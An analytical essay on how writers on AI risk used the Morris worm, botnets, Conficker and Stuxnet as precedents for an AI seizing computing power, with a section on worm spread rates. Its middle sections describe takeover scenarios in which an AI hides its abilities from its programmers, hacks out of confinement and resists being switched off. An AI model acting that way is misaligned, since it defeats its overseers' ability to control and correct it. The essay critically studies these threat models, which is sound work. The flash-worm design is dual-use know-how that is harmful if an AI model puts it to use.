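# Botnets, Stuxnet and computer worms as precedents for an AI seizing computing power

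## Worms, botnets and state malware before 2015

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, over a network or on removable drives. A botnet is a set of infected computers that someone other than their owners controls remotely. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, was a program designed to sabotage the centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme. Before 2015, writers on AI risk cited all three as evidence that software could secretly take over large amounts of hardware. They inferred that a superintelligence, meaning a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in almost every domain, could do the same. Their examples span some thirty years and have little in common as projects. Corporate researchers wrote the earliest programs, and a graduate student, criminals and governments wrote the later ones.

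Malware is software that acts on a computer against its owner's wishes. Most worms are malware, though the earliest were not. In *The Internet Worm Incident*, Spafford (1991) defined a worm as a program that runs on its own and passes a complete working copy of itself to other machines, and a virus as code that adds itself to another program and runs only when that program does. Usage was loose for years, and several authors in the 1980s used "virus" for what a specialist would now call a "worm".

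Each computer in a botnet is called a bot. The operator sends orders to the bots through a command channel, such as a chat server or a website that every bot contacts at intervals. A worm can infect thousands of machines without giving its author any way to send them orders.

A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not know about and so has not fixed. An air gap is the physical separation of a computer or network from the internet. It stops anything that travels only by network, but not a program on a removable drive. The usual measure of computing speed is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. These operations are additions, multiplications and similar steps on numbers with a fractional part.

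### The Xerox worms

Programs that move between computers are nearly as old as computer networks. In the early 1970s an engineer at Bolt Beranek and Newman wrote Creeper, which would start printing a file on one machine of the Arpanet (the forerunner of the internet), stop, transfer itself to another machine and continue there. A colleague made a version that also left copies behind, and a second program, Reaper, moved through the network logging the copies out. Shoch and Hupp (1982) recount this history in *The "Worm" Programs* as background to their own experiments at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, which they first described in *Notes on the "Worm" programs* (1980). Theirs were the first such programs to be called worms. They took the name from John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*, in which nobody can kill a program called a "tapeworm" without destroying the network.

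Shoch and Hupp wanted to get more computing done. The centre had over 100 Alto computers on one local network, and at night most of them sat idle except for a routine memory test. They proposed treating the building's computers as a single 100-processor machine that lacked a program to run.

A worm consisted of segments, one on each machine it occupied. To grow, a segment sent a short message to the next address on the network to check whether that computer was idle. If it was, the segment sent a request for the computer to restart and load its program from the segment instead of from the usual server. That computer then received a copy of the worm and began searching for another machine. The segments also exchanged regular status reports. If one stopped reporting, the others treated it as failed and found a replacement.

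The worms could spread only to machines that accepted a request to restart, because no program could force a running Alto to restart over the network. Shoch and Hupp gave the worms no code for writing to a local disk, so a disk left in an idle computer was safe. A user could take a machine back at any time by restarting it.

They used this mechanism to run practical programs. One worm displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building. Another was an alarm clock that telephoned the user and kept a copy of the call list on every segment so that no single failure could lose it. A third produced animation. A control machine sent out the coordinates of objects, the worm's segments computed finished frames in parallel, and the control machine played them back. The largest jobs tested the network, with as many as 120 computers exchanging packets to find faulty connections.

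Shoch and Hupp also lost control of their worms. One night they left a small worm running on a few machines, and the next morning they found that dozens of computers had crashed. If anyone restarted one, the worm loaded itself and crashed it again. They suspected that a copy had been corrupted on its way between machines, so that each new segment failed on starting and the surviving segments kept looking for more machines. Some of the affected computers were in locked rooms. The pair had built in an emergency stop, a special packet that would halt every running worm. They used it to stop the worm, which left 100 crashed machines around the building.

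A worm could also grow too large without being corrupted. If a worm had one segment at each end of a cable and someone disconnected the middle, each segment would lose contact with the other and start a replacement. Once the cable was reconnected, there would be two worms of two segments each. Shoch and Hupp responded by adding more error checking and a separate monitoring program that could shrink or shut down a worm. After the test period, the worms ran without trouble, one of them for over a month.

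Worms were first built to borrow computing power. This worked on near-identical machines in one organisation, whose users had agreed to lend them. The next famous worm spread without the permission of the machines' users.

### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers. It could run on only two kinds, Sun 3 workstations and VAX computers, and only under the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University who helped to organise the response, describes several ways in:

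- Sendmail, the standard mail program, had a debugging option that let a remote sender address a message to a set of commands instead of a person. The receiving machine then carried out the commands.
- The finger service, which answered questions about a machine's users, set aside 512 bytes for each question. The worm sent 536. The excess overwrote the record of what the program was to do next, and a VAX would then run the worm's instructions.
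- Unix kept its users' encrypted passwords in a file that anyone could read. The worm encrypted guesses and compared the results, starting with the user's own name forwards and backwards, then a built-in list of 432 words, then the machine's own dictionary. Some sites reported that more than half of their passwords fell this way.
- Many machines admitted users of certain other machines without a password, and the worm followed these links of trust.

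Whichever method succeeded, the worm then planted a 99-line program on the target, which compiled and ran it. The program connected back to the attacking computer and fetched two versions of the main worm, one for Sun computers and one for VAX computers. If either ran, the new copy hid its traces and began attacking other machines.

Morris had foreseen that copies might pile up on one computer, and his remedy failed. Each copy was supposed to check for another on the same machine, and if it found one, a random choice decided which would quit. But the loser kept running until it was well into its password guessing, and one copy in seven never checked. Spafford thinks Morris may have added this exemption to get past decoys that administrators might set up to make real copies quit, and names it as the likely main cause of the overload. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis 1989),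 an analysis by two members of the MIT team that took the program apart, puts more weight on timing. When several copies reached a clean machine within seconds of each other, most of them failed the check, and later checks could not make them quit.

Repeated infection by the worm overloaded computers. A gateway computer in quiet hours would normally have fewer than ten processes waiting for the processor, but the number rose to 100 at the University of Utah, and Princeton's main machine crashed at 68. Machines running several copies of the worm also attacked others faster. Eichin and Rochlis regard the reinfection fault as the reason the worm failed, since the load made people notice it and fight back. Programmers at Berkeley had a stopgap within twelve hours.

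Morris had no command channel, so he could not control or stop the worm from a distance. Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, written fifteen years later, notes that the code contained nothing to damage a system or halt the spread. The Xerox worms, by contrast, had an emergency stop. About once in every fifteen infections, Morris's worm tried to send a single byte to a computer at Berkeley, perhaps to keep count, but the instruction was faulty and it never sent one. The worm infected thousands of machines at most, and it used their computing time to guess passwords and look for more machines.

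The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, found that the worm did no lasting damage beyond lost computer and staff time. According to GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), most sites were clear of the worm after two days. Classified military and government networks escaped because they had no physical connection to the internet, an early example of protection by an air gap. A federal court convicted Morris in January 1990 and later sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine of $10,050.

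The figure usually given for the Morris worm, 6,000 infected computers or a tenth of the internet, came from a television interview. On the night of 3 November, a Boston camera crew visited MIT, where two officials told them that the internet had 60,000 host computers and that the worm had infected perhaps 10 percent of the 2,000 at MIT. Eichin and Rochlis call that rate "a pure guess". Some reporters explained that they had applied MIT's rate to the whole internet, while others simply wrote that at least 6,000 machines had been hit. Purdue cyberTAP's *Do you know what the Morris worm is?* (2024) still gives the number as fact. The programmer Paul Graham, who was at Harvard at the time, tells much the same story of its origin in *The Submarine* (2005), where he says he was present when the number "was cooked up".

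Nobody could check the familiar figure of 10 percent of the internet afterwards, because restarting a computer removed the worm and, as Graham points out, also erased the evidence. *A Tour of the Worm*, Seeley's early analysis from the University of Utah, said only "hundreds or thousands". GAO found no official count and objected to extrapolating from MIT, since other sites may not have had the same share of vulnerable machines. It cited a Harvard researcher who had questioned users over the network and estimated 1,000 to 3,000 infected machines. Spafford later estimated 3,000 to 6,000. The plausible range is therefore about 2 to 10 percent of the internet, with the familiar figure at the top.

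### From mischief to profit

Malware was still a curiosity in 1988, when about one new virus appeared each month. By 2003, Spafford reports, security companies were learning of more than ten new pieces of malware a day, and well over 95 percent of known viruses and worms attacked Microsoft products. A single flaw could now expose an enormous number of similar machines. Worms such as Code Red in 2001 and Slammer in January 2003 spread very widely this way and disrupted networks, but they earned their creators no evident income.

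According to *Webbots and Machinic Agency* (2012), an essay on automated software, breaking into machines to make money became the main use of viruses and worms in 2003 and the years just after. Typically, a user opened a contaminated email or downloaded something from a compromised website. One piece of malware then took control of the computer, a second disabled its protection, and a third might start searching for further victims. The computer joined a botnet without its owner noticing.

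Criminals could earn money from a botnet in several ways. Bots could send spam in bulk and copy credit card details and passwords for fraud. Thousands of them could also flood a website with requests at the same moment until it collapsed, which is called a distributed denial-of-service attack. Some criminals threatened such attacks to extort money, at first mainly from online gambling sites. Others rented out their botnets by the job.

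Botnet operators also had a financial reason to keep their programs quiet. A worm that made its host unusable, as Morris's did, would deprive the operator of a machine that was earning money. Bowden (2012), in *Worm*, follows Phil Porras, a researcher at the institute SRI International in California, who monitored a block of 65,536 internet addresses for new infections. By early evening on 20 November 2008, his log had reached its 137th entry. Security companies already knew almost all of the malware he saw, but none of the 37 companies on his list recognised number 137, which was Conficker, a worm that went on to join millions of computers into a botnet.

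Porras had seen malware grow from petty vandalism into major crime, and by then governments were writing it too. The line between criminal and government hacking was never sharp. *Webbots and Machinic Agency* cites a case from 2002 in which Russia used criminal hackers to bring down the websites of its Chechen opponents. But a government that wants to spy or sabotage usually targets particular computers, whereas a spammer can use almost any computer with an internet connection. Spying malware succeeds if it copies the right documents from one ministry. Stuxnet was also targeted, but at machinery instead of documents. It used several zero-days to reach the system that controlled the speed of Iran's centrifuges.

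### The cases and what each can show

In order of date, the main cases are these:

- **Late 1970s to 1982:** researchers at Xerox run worms on idle office computers, with permission.
- **November 1988:** the Morris worm spreads across the internet and overloads the machines it enters.
- **2001 and 2003:** Code Red and Slammer spread through flaws in Microsoft software.
- **From about 2003:** criminals assemble botnets for spam, fraud and flooding attacks.
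- **November 2008:** Conficker appears and builds a botnet of millions of machines.
- **2010:** Stuxnet comes to light.

Capturing machines, using their computing power and damaging equipment are different things, and a program can do one without the others. These cases therefore do not form a single record of software "taking over" computers. Shoch and Hupp used the power of 100 computers with permission, so they captured none. Morris captured machines but got almost no useful work out of them. Conficker captured far more, but according to Bowden's publisher, experts did not know for sure what it was for. Stuxnet is important because of the equipment it was built to damage, and it would have mattered just as much if it had given its makers no computing power. An AI looking for hardware to run on would need computing power it could actually use, which a count of infected machines does not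 measure.

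## What AI-risk writers said the precedents proved

Between 2010 and 2015, several writers on AI risk cited worms, botnets or Stuxnet to support their case, most of them only in a sentence, a footnote or a line of a table. Some used the examples to show what hardware an AI could run on. Others used them to show how an AI might escape from confinement or how code could damage machinery.

### Hardware for an AI to run on

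Kaj Sotala, a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, was early to argue that an AI might use botnets to gain computing power. *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening* (Sotala, 2010) listed copying among the advantages that an AI might have over people. A person can do only one thing at a time, whereas an AI could run many copies of itself that constantly exchanged information, so people would face something more like a perfectly coordinated society than a lone genius. Each copy would need a computer, and Sotala wrote that an AI "might simply buy large amounts of hardware, or acquire processing resources illegally". The illegal method he described was a botnet.

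To show the scale, Sotala cited studies that put the largest botnets at anywhere from a few thousand bots to 350,000. A top personal computer of the time could reach 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s. Folding@home, whose volunteers lend spare computing time to protein research, had 290,000 active clients and reached around 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. It gave Sotala a useful comparison because it had about as many machines as a large botnet and its output was known, but like the Xerox worms, it ran with the owners' permission. Sotala added that coordination between copies of the AI would depend on bandwidth, and that the amount needed was hard to estimate.

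*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. It describes a "hardware overhang", in which cheap computers are already plentiful when someone writes the software for AGI, so that thousands or millions of copies could run at once. Citing a 2012 article by Sotala, the survey says AGIs "could also plausibly take control of Internet-connected machines" for their computing power, and adds that such machines "are regularly compromised".

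Their evidence is in a footnote, which gives the same range of botnet sizes and then covers how fast worms spread. Slammer infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, while Code Red took fourteen hours to infect more than 359,000 machines. The footnote also includes a theoretical claim that modern malware could reach any susceptible machine on the internet within tens of seconds of its release, though no worm had done this.

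The footnote takes its speeds from the worms Slammer and Code Red and its sizes from botnets, so it does not show that anyone had built a large botnet in ten minutes. The sizes were too cautious, though, because both texts took them from a review published in 2007, the year before the far larger Conficker botnet began to form. Sotala and Yampolskiy also wrote that an AGI with some money could legally rent a very large amount of computing power for a short time, since Amazon and Google rent it out by the hour.

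Buying and renting are also the main ways an AI gets more computing power in *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014), the best-known book of the period. The book discusses how an AI with roughly human abilities might improve further, including by running on more hardware. If the AI ran on a single personal computer, a million dollars would buy thousands of times as much computing power, but expansion would cost far more if it needed a supercomputer. Bostrom added in brackets that in certain scenarios an AI could get computing power by other means, "such as by commandeering botnets".

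That aside is the clearest reference to botnets in the book. The index has no entry for botnets, Conficker or Stuxnet, and the text has no confirmed mention of Conficker or Stuxnet. An AI that commandeered a botnet would also be taking over a network that criminals had already assembled, so it would not need to do the spreading itself. A page later, Bostrom lists the ways to expand an AI's hardware as buying computers, customising chips, building factories and advancing the technology. He does not include theft, so his argument that hardware would be easy to expand does not depend on botnets being useful to an AI.

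People on internet forums put the case more strongly. In one exchange about whether a superhuman machine would be "everywhere moments later" once someone connected it to the internet, a commenter wrote, "Every botnet with millions of computers is a proof of concept." According to another reply, the prediction only assumed that a superhuman machine could do what people already did routinely, so anyone who rejected it had to expect computer security to improve a great deal. A more careful reply was that an AI might be unable to move itself so quickly, but with preparation it could soon control many remote computers. Botnets are evidence that an AI could give orders to many machines, but not that it could run on them.

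### Escape and takeover

Computing power is only one of the things that an AI might gain by breaking into computers. In chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI to take control of the world: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Hacking means finding and exploiting security flaws in computer systems, and the table gives four uses for it:

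- The AI "can expropriate computational resources over the Internet".
- An AI that its makers have confined can escape through a security hole.
- It can steal money.
- It can hijack infrastructure, military robots and similar equipment.

According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, a skill counts as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI with the hacking superpower would outmatch all human attackers and defenders together. Past worms show how much people achieved with far less skill, but they cannot show that this level is attainable.

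Bostrom then describes a takeover scenario in which the AI uses these superpowers. It has four phases. In the first, researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve itself. In the second, it becomes better at AI design than they are, and its abilities rise very fast. In the third, covert preparation, the AI hides its progress from its programmers and pretends to be cooperative and docile. If it is on an isolated computer, it persuades someone to give it internet access or hacks its way out. "Spreading over the Internet may enable the AI to expand its hardware capacity", he writes, and it might also make money, legally or not, to buy more. It could take control of robotic equipment and automated laboratories, or recruit people to act for it. The fourth phase begins when the AI is strong enough that it no longer needs secrecy.

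In this sequence the AI becomes superintelligent on its developers' own hardware before it spreads, so the captured machines add to a lead it already has. The aside about botnets concerns an earlier stage, when an AI of roughly human ability might use extra hardware to pull ahead. Captured computing power would matter much more then, because without it the AI might stay at the human level.

Bostrom's detailed example of a takeover, which comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at MIRI, uses nanotechnology and no captured computers. An AI works out how to design useful proteins, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, and pays someone to mix the results or tricks them into it. The mixture forms the beginnings of a self-building nanotechnology. Commenting on the example, Bostrom writes that "a superintelligence's power resides in its brain, not its hands." He grants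 that more networked equipment might help an AI and that better cybersecurity might hinder it, but doubts that either would change the outcome.

Bostrom comes closest to arguing from the history of security in a later chapter, on keeping an AI in a box. An AI with no robotic arms or network connection might still send radio signals by moving electrons around its own circuits in the right pattern. Its keepers could block the signals by enclosing the machine in a metal mesh, but they would have to wonder how many other flaws they had missed. Bostrom adds that people should treat each failure of a supposedly foolproof design as a warning against overconfidence. He is arguing from past experience of unexpected flaws in general, not from any particular worm.

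James Barrat, a documentary film-maker, opens *Our Final Invention* (2013) with a story about an AI's escape. The chapter is called "The Busy Child", after an AI that takes in information at great speed and passes the human level. *Relying on the Kindness of Machines* (Eshelman and Derrick, 2015), an article in an American military journal, retells the episode and quotes from it. In the story, the AI's overseers disconnect it from the internet. Barrat reasons that it will still want energy, money or anything else that helps it reach its goals, and that it will not want anyone to turn it off, so it will try to "expand out of the secure facility that contains it". In a Smithsonian magazine interview, *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*, he predicted that such machines "won't hesitate to beg, borrow, steal and worse".

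Much of this rests on a 2008 argument by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro that almost any goal gives a system reason to protect itself and gather resources. In a passage that Eshelman and Derrick quote, Omohundro predicted that without special precautions such a system "will try to break into other machines and make copies of itself". The precedents don't support this part of the case. Morris's worm broke into other machines because Morris wrote it to. At most, the history of malware shows what an AI could do if it were already trying to get more computers.

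### Damage to machinery

The Stuxnet chapter of *Our Final Invention*, the last but one, has a different subject. A reader's review, Mountain Beltway's *Our Final Invention, by James Barrat*, summarises its account of the program. American and Israeli intelligence developed Stuxnet, which probably delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a couple of years, and people were now trading it on the black market. The review reports three lessons that Barrat draws:

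- **Code can break machines.** A program aimed at the right software can damage physical equipment.
- **The target can be swapped.** Stuxnet looked for the centrifuges and ignored everything else, which helped it to stay hidden. Someone could replace the centrifuges with a different target, such as the software that runs an electricity grid.
- **The makers lost control of it.** They did so even though their only opponents were human.

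Barrat writes that in a long power cut across the United States, petrol stations could not pump fuel, so lorries would stop, food would not reach the shops, and people would starve.

All three lessons are about sabotage or control rather than computing power. An AI could threaten people in these ways with very little hardware of its own. The lesson about losing control is the most relevant to AI in general, because readers may infer from it that a program able to plan would be even harder to control. But Stuxnet had no plans of its own. Its makers lost control of copies of a tool, which is different from facing a program that works against them.

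Mountain Beltway lists no lesson about isolation, although the Busy Child's overseers cut it off from every network and Stuxnet is famous for reaching computers with no internet connection. The parallel would be imperfect, because governments on the outside worked to get Stuxnet into an isolated plant, while the Busy Child would have to find helpers before it could get out of isolation.

Eshelman and Derrick themselves used a longer list of cases in their April 2015 article in *Joint Force Quarterly*, a journal from the US National Defense University's press. They defined "adversarial" technology as software, hardware or systems that work against human interests without human control or intervention. They thought the ILOVEYOU worm of 2000, Code Red, the MyDoom worm of 2004 and Heartbleed, a security bug disclosed in 2014, came close to meeting this definition. Stuxnet, they wrote, "could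 meet some of the requirements of dangerous autonomous pseudo-intelligence".

Their main point was that programs with simple goals set by people had affected economies and defence departments around the world, without any hostility or political aims of their own. They then asked what would happen if such a program could adapt much better, or became more sophisticated than its developers. Some of their examples fit the definition only loosely. Heartbleed was a flaw in widely used encryption software that a person had to exploit, and ILOVEYOU needed people to open an email attachment. But the two authors drew only modest conclusions from their examples. They accepted that AI might never reach the human level, and they asked the Department of Defense for a working group and for research into giving machines ethics.

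### The argument in six premises

None of these passages sets out the whole case for an AI seizing computing power. Put together, they give something like this:

1. **Machines are easy to capture.** Sotala and Yampolskiy rely on the fact that attackers regularly break into computers connected to the internet.
2. **Capture can be fast.** Their examples are Slammer and Code Red.
3. **Capture can stay hidden.** Bostrom has the AI prepare in secret, and Barrat treats Stuxnet's narrow choice of target as a form of stealth.
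4. **The captured power is large.** Sotala points to botnets of up to 350,000 machines and to the output of Folding@home.
5. **An AI can use that power.** More computers mean more copies of the AI, or faster ones.
6. **A superintelligence would do all this better than people.** Human criminals and spies have managed the earlier steps, so a more capable attacker should manage them too.

The conclusion is that a superintelligence with internet access could secretly gain a great deal of computing power. The argument also assumes that it would want to, which is the part Omohundro argued for.

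The support for each premise comes from a different program. Slammer was fast, Stuxnet was stealthy, criminal botnets were large, and Folding@home did useful calculations. No single program did all four, and one that did heavy computation might struggle to stay hidden. People noticed Morris's worm because it used so much of each machine's processing time. A bot that sends spam can leave most of a computer's capacity to the owner, but an AI would use that capacity itself, and the more it took, the more likely the owner would be to notice. So evidence that capture can stay hidden and evidence that the hardware is powerful do not together show that an AI could use the power in secret.

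The precedents give the least support to the premise that an AI can use the captured computing power, since nobody before 2015 had run anything like a general AI on a botnet. The premise rests instead on how easily software can be copied. In a passage of his book reprinted as AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom says that one can quickly make enough exact copies of a program "to fill the available hardware base". This is true when each copy fits on one machine. If a copy has to be spread across many home computers, whether this works also depends on the connections between them, as some forum commenters pointed out at the time.

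The claim that a superintelligence would do better than people assumes that a large gain in intelligence would bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, questioned this assumption of Bostrom's in a review of *Superintelligence* that *Superintelligence 8* quotes. Bostrom compares the relation between a superintelligence and a person to that between a person and a mouse. Davis asks, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" An elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but not the power over it that a person has.

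Extra intelligence would probably help with some hacking tasks more than others. It should help a great deal with finding a flaw in a program, writing code to exploit it, or writing a message that fools the person at the keyboard, because these are mostly matters of thought. It would help less with a victim's slow internet connection or an old laptop's limited memory. A superintelligence could choose better machines or make its software smaller, but it would still be limited by the hardware that existed.

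### Existence proofs and estimates

The forum remark about a "proof of concept" describes the logic of most of these passages well. They rely on existence proofs, which show that something is possible by giving one case of it, however unusual. Conficker, for example, disproves the claim that no program could ever capture a million computers without their owners' consent.

Estimating how likely attempts of this kind are to succeed requires counting the failures too. The programs in the AI-risk literature are a poor sample for this purpose because they became famous by spreading unusually fast or far, while almost all other malware is forgotten. The chance that a given worm will spread as Slammer did is very small.

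An existence proof also covers only what happened. Past cases prove that people can capture many machines quickly and can capture machines without the owners noticing, but not that an AI could run on captured machines.

A chain of premises makes the difference sharper. The chance that the whole argument holds is the chance of the first premise, multiplied by the chance of the second given the first, and so on down the list:

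P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

If each of these chances were 95 percent, the combined chance would be about 74 percent. At 80 percent each, it would be about 26 percent. These numbers are only illustrations, but the result depends heavily on the individual chances, which a list of famous worms does not provide.

The calculation could also understate the risk. The chances rise and fall together, because an AI that was very good at finding flaws would capture machines more easily, faster and probably more quietly. The product also covers only this one route to success, and an AI that failed to build a botnet might rent servers with stolen money.

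Bostrom relies on this second point. He writes that any concrete scenario "can at best establish a lower bound" on how quickly and efficiently a superintelligence could get what it wants, since it might find a better plan than any people can think of. The reasoning is sound as long as the scenario would work. If a plan to take over home computers fails because the AI cannot run on them, it sets no lower bound, and the argument then depends on the general claim that a superintelligence would find some other way.

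Most of the writers used the precedents to show what was possible. Sotala gave figures for size and speed, but not for probability. Sotala and Yampolskiy claimed only that a seizure of machines was plausible, and Eshelman and Derrick argued that the possibility deserved attention. Barrat was the most confident about what machines would do, but he based that confidence on the argument about drives and used Stuxnet to show that code could cause physical harm.

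Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence with no equals and no effective safety measures "would likely" reorganise the Earth's resources to suit its goals. But he held that one could conclude this "without knowing anything about the detailed means" it would use, so his claim did not depend on worms or botnets. None of these writers used the record of past malware to estimate how likely an AI would be to succeed.

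### Later uses of the same cases

In 2023, after large language models had made the question more concrete, a set of four catastrophe scenarios included one in which a model in about 2030 had acquired a drive to gather information. In the scenario, the model broke into computers with graphics processors, the chips that run large models, until it had thousands of copies of itself, either in smaller data centres or on a massive botnet.

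The writer judged whether this was realistic by comparing it with the sizes of past botnets and with Folding@home, as Sotala had done, and by consulting specialists. A computer security researcher mentioned Slammer as a worm that had infected many machines very quickly, but thought that security had generally improved since and gave very wide margins of error. The writer estimated the chance that something like each scenario was possible at between 3 and 20 percent, and distinguished this from the chance that it would happen. He also thought that data centres were a more promising source of computing power than home computers.

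*You can't just unplug superintelligence*, a short essay from 2025, disputes the common suggestion that people could switch off a dangerous AI. It cites the Morris worm, ILOVEYOU, Conficker, Stuxnet and WannaCry, a 2017 worm that locked files and demanded payment. In each case, according to the essay, "unplugging machines did little" because the software was already spreading out of reach. The lesson is that once an AI has copied itself widely, nobody can be sure of having found every copy.

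Conficker is a better example of a worm that is hard to remove than the Morris worm, which most sites had cleared within days. A reader commenting under the essay made a more basic objection, that an AI could not slip from one computer to another as a virus does because it is too large. A typical virus takes up a few megabytes or less, while the full version of the language model DeepSeek-R1 takes up 400 gigabytes.

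Security specialists have used the same history to reassure people. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) disputes the idea that only AI can defend against AI. It cites the Morris worm, Slammer and Emotet, a botnet that had infected 1.6 million systems by its takedown in January 2021, as examples of the partly or fully automated attacks that have been normal for decades. If defenders have faced such attacks since 1988, an attack is not new merely because it moves faster than a person can respond.

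This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks speed is what makes AI dangerous. It is weaker against the writers of 2010 to 2015, who expected an attacker that could also think. Slammer spread in minutes, but it relied on a single flaw and could not look for another when someone fixed it.

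## How fast a worm can spread

Code Red and Slammer both spread by scanning, in which an infected machine picked internet addresses at random and attacked any computer it found there. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) showed that a standard equation for epidemics roughly matches the spread of Code Red. The equation also explains why a scanning worm can cover the internet so quickly and why it then stops growing.

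### The spread equation

Let *a* be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected. Let *K* be the number of new victims that one infected machine finds per hour at the start, when almost every vulnerable machine is still clean. As the worm spreads, more of the machines it finds already have it. Only a fraction 1 − *a* are still clean, so each infected machine now gains *K*(1 − *a*) victims an hour. Multiplying by the share already infected gives the growth of the whole outbreak:

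da/dt = K a (1 − a)

The solution is an S-shaped curve:

a = e<sup>K(t − T)</sup> / (1 + e<sup>K(t − T)</sup>)

Here *t* is the time and *T* is the time at which the worm has infected half of the vulnerable machines. Long before *T*, growth is exponential and the number of infected machines doubles every (ln 2)/*K* hours, or about 0.69/*K*. Growth is fastest at *T*. It then slows because most attacks land on machines that already have the worm, and it ends when no uninfected vulnerable machines remain.

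There are 2<sup>32</sup>, or about 4.3 billion, possible addresses of the kind these worms scanned. If *N* of them belong to vulnerable machines and each infected machine tries *s* addresses an hour, *K* is roughly *s* × *N* / 2<sup>32</sup>. A worm therefore spreads faster if it scans faster or if more machines share the flaw. *N* also limits how many machines the worm can ever reach.

The model uses the same *K* for every infected machine, however slow its connection, and leaves out firewalls and anyone who repairs or switches off a computer during the outbreak.

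### Three measured outbreaks

Researchers measured these worms by recording traffic to blocks of unused addresses. Ordinary users have almost no reason to contact these addresses, but a worm that picks addresses at random hits them constantly. The largest blocks covered 1/256 of all addresses, so they received about one in every 256 packets from a random scanner.

**Code Red** attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001. The first version barely spread because its author had given every copy the same starting value for its random numbers, so each infected machine attacked the same addresses in the same order. A corrected version appeared on 19 July and caused a 14-hour outbreak. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, puts the total at more than 359,000 infected machines, counting every address that sent at least two connection requests to machines that did not exist. At its peak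 the worm infected more than 2,000 machines a minute.

Staniford and colleagues fitted Code Red's July outbreak with a *K* of 1.8 an hour, which means the number of infected servers doubled about every 23 minutes. A later paper on Slammer gives Code Red's doubling time as 37 minutes. The worm stopped spreading at midnight UTC at the end of 19 July because its author had programmed it to, and by then it had found most of the vulnerable servers.

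Code Red survived on computers with inaccurate clocks and began spreading again on 1 August. Its code had not changed, but *K* was only about 0.7. Staniford and colleagues inferred that administrators had fixed more than half of the vulnerable servers in the meantime. Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected addresses that day, roughly three-quarters of the July total, which suggests that a smaller share had been fixed. Counting addresses is an imperfect way to count machines, since one computer can reconnect under a new address, but both results show that repairs had reduced *N*.

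**Slammer** attacked Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet that needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed, about 4,000 a second on average. Code Red managed about 11 attempts a second because it had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply.

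The best record of Slammer's early spread comes from an unused network at the University of Wisconsin, though a fault interrupted the recording after 2 minutes and 40 seconds. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, report that their monitors detected 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. They treat this as a lower bound because mistakes in the worm's random number generator meant that many copies would never have tried an address the researchers were monitoring.

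Slammer slowed after about three minutes, as its copies competed for bandwidth and some networks failed under the load. Many sites began to block its packets within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every machine it could. Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier.

**Witty** showed that a worm could also exploit much less common software. On 19 March 2004 it began attacking a flaw in Internet Security Systems' security products, a day after the company announced the flaw. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, tracked it through a block of unused addresses at the University of California, San Diego. It infected about 12,000 machines, nearly all of those vulnerable, in 45 minutes. They give no doubling time, but their figures imply about four minutes. At the peak, an infected machine sent an average of 970 packets a second, and about one address in 360,000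 belonged to a vulnerable machine, so each copy found a victim roughly every six minutes.

Witty also had an unusual start, with 110 machines infected in the first ten seconds. Shannon and Moore concluded that its author had either prepared a list of targets or taken over some machines beforehand. Errata Security's *The (wrong) theory* (2014) disputes that account and notes that most of the early victims were in a block of addresses belonging to an American army base. In *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event* (2005), Kumar, Paxson and Weaver worked out the state of each copy's random number generator from the packets it sent. They too found that the worm had targeted a military base at the start, and also that an error by the worm's author prevented any copy from ever trying about 10 percent of internet addresses.

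Witty stopped spreading because it had run out of targets, and the infected machines then began to become inactive. After every 20,000 packets, the worm overwrote a random part of the hard disk, which eventually crashed the computer. Half of the infected machines were inactive within twelve hours. Filtering and repairs contributed, but Shannon and Moore thought the crashes were the main reason. An attacker who wanted computing power would have gained very little from Witty.

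### Faster worms on paper

Random scanning wastes most of a worm's packets. With 75,000 vulnerable machines on the internet, only about one Slammer packet in 57,000 could reach one of them. An attacker who already had a list of vulnerable addresses could skip most of the search.

In 2002, before Slammer existed, Staniford and colleagues simulated a worm that started with a list of 10,000 targets and gave each new copy half of its remaining list. The copies then scanned the rest of the internet in a shared order to reduce duplicate scans. The simulated worm infected nearly all of 300,000 vulnerable machines in about 15 minutes.

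Staniford and colleagues' more extreme design, the "flash worm", starts with a list of almost every likely target. The first copy divides the list among ten machines, each of those divides its part among ten more, and seven rounds are enough to reach three million servers. Even on a slow home connection, a machine could send ten copies of a 5-kilobyte program in about three seconds, so they calculated that the whole process would take less than 30 seconds.

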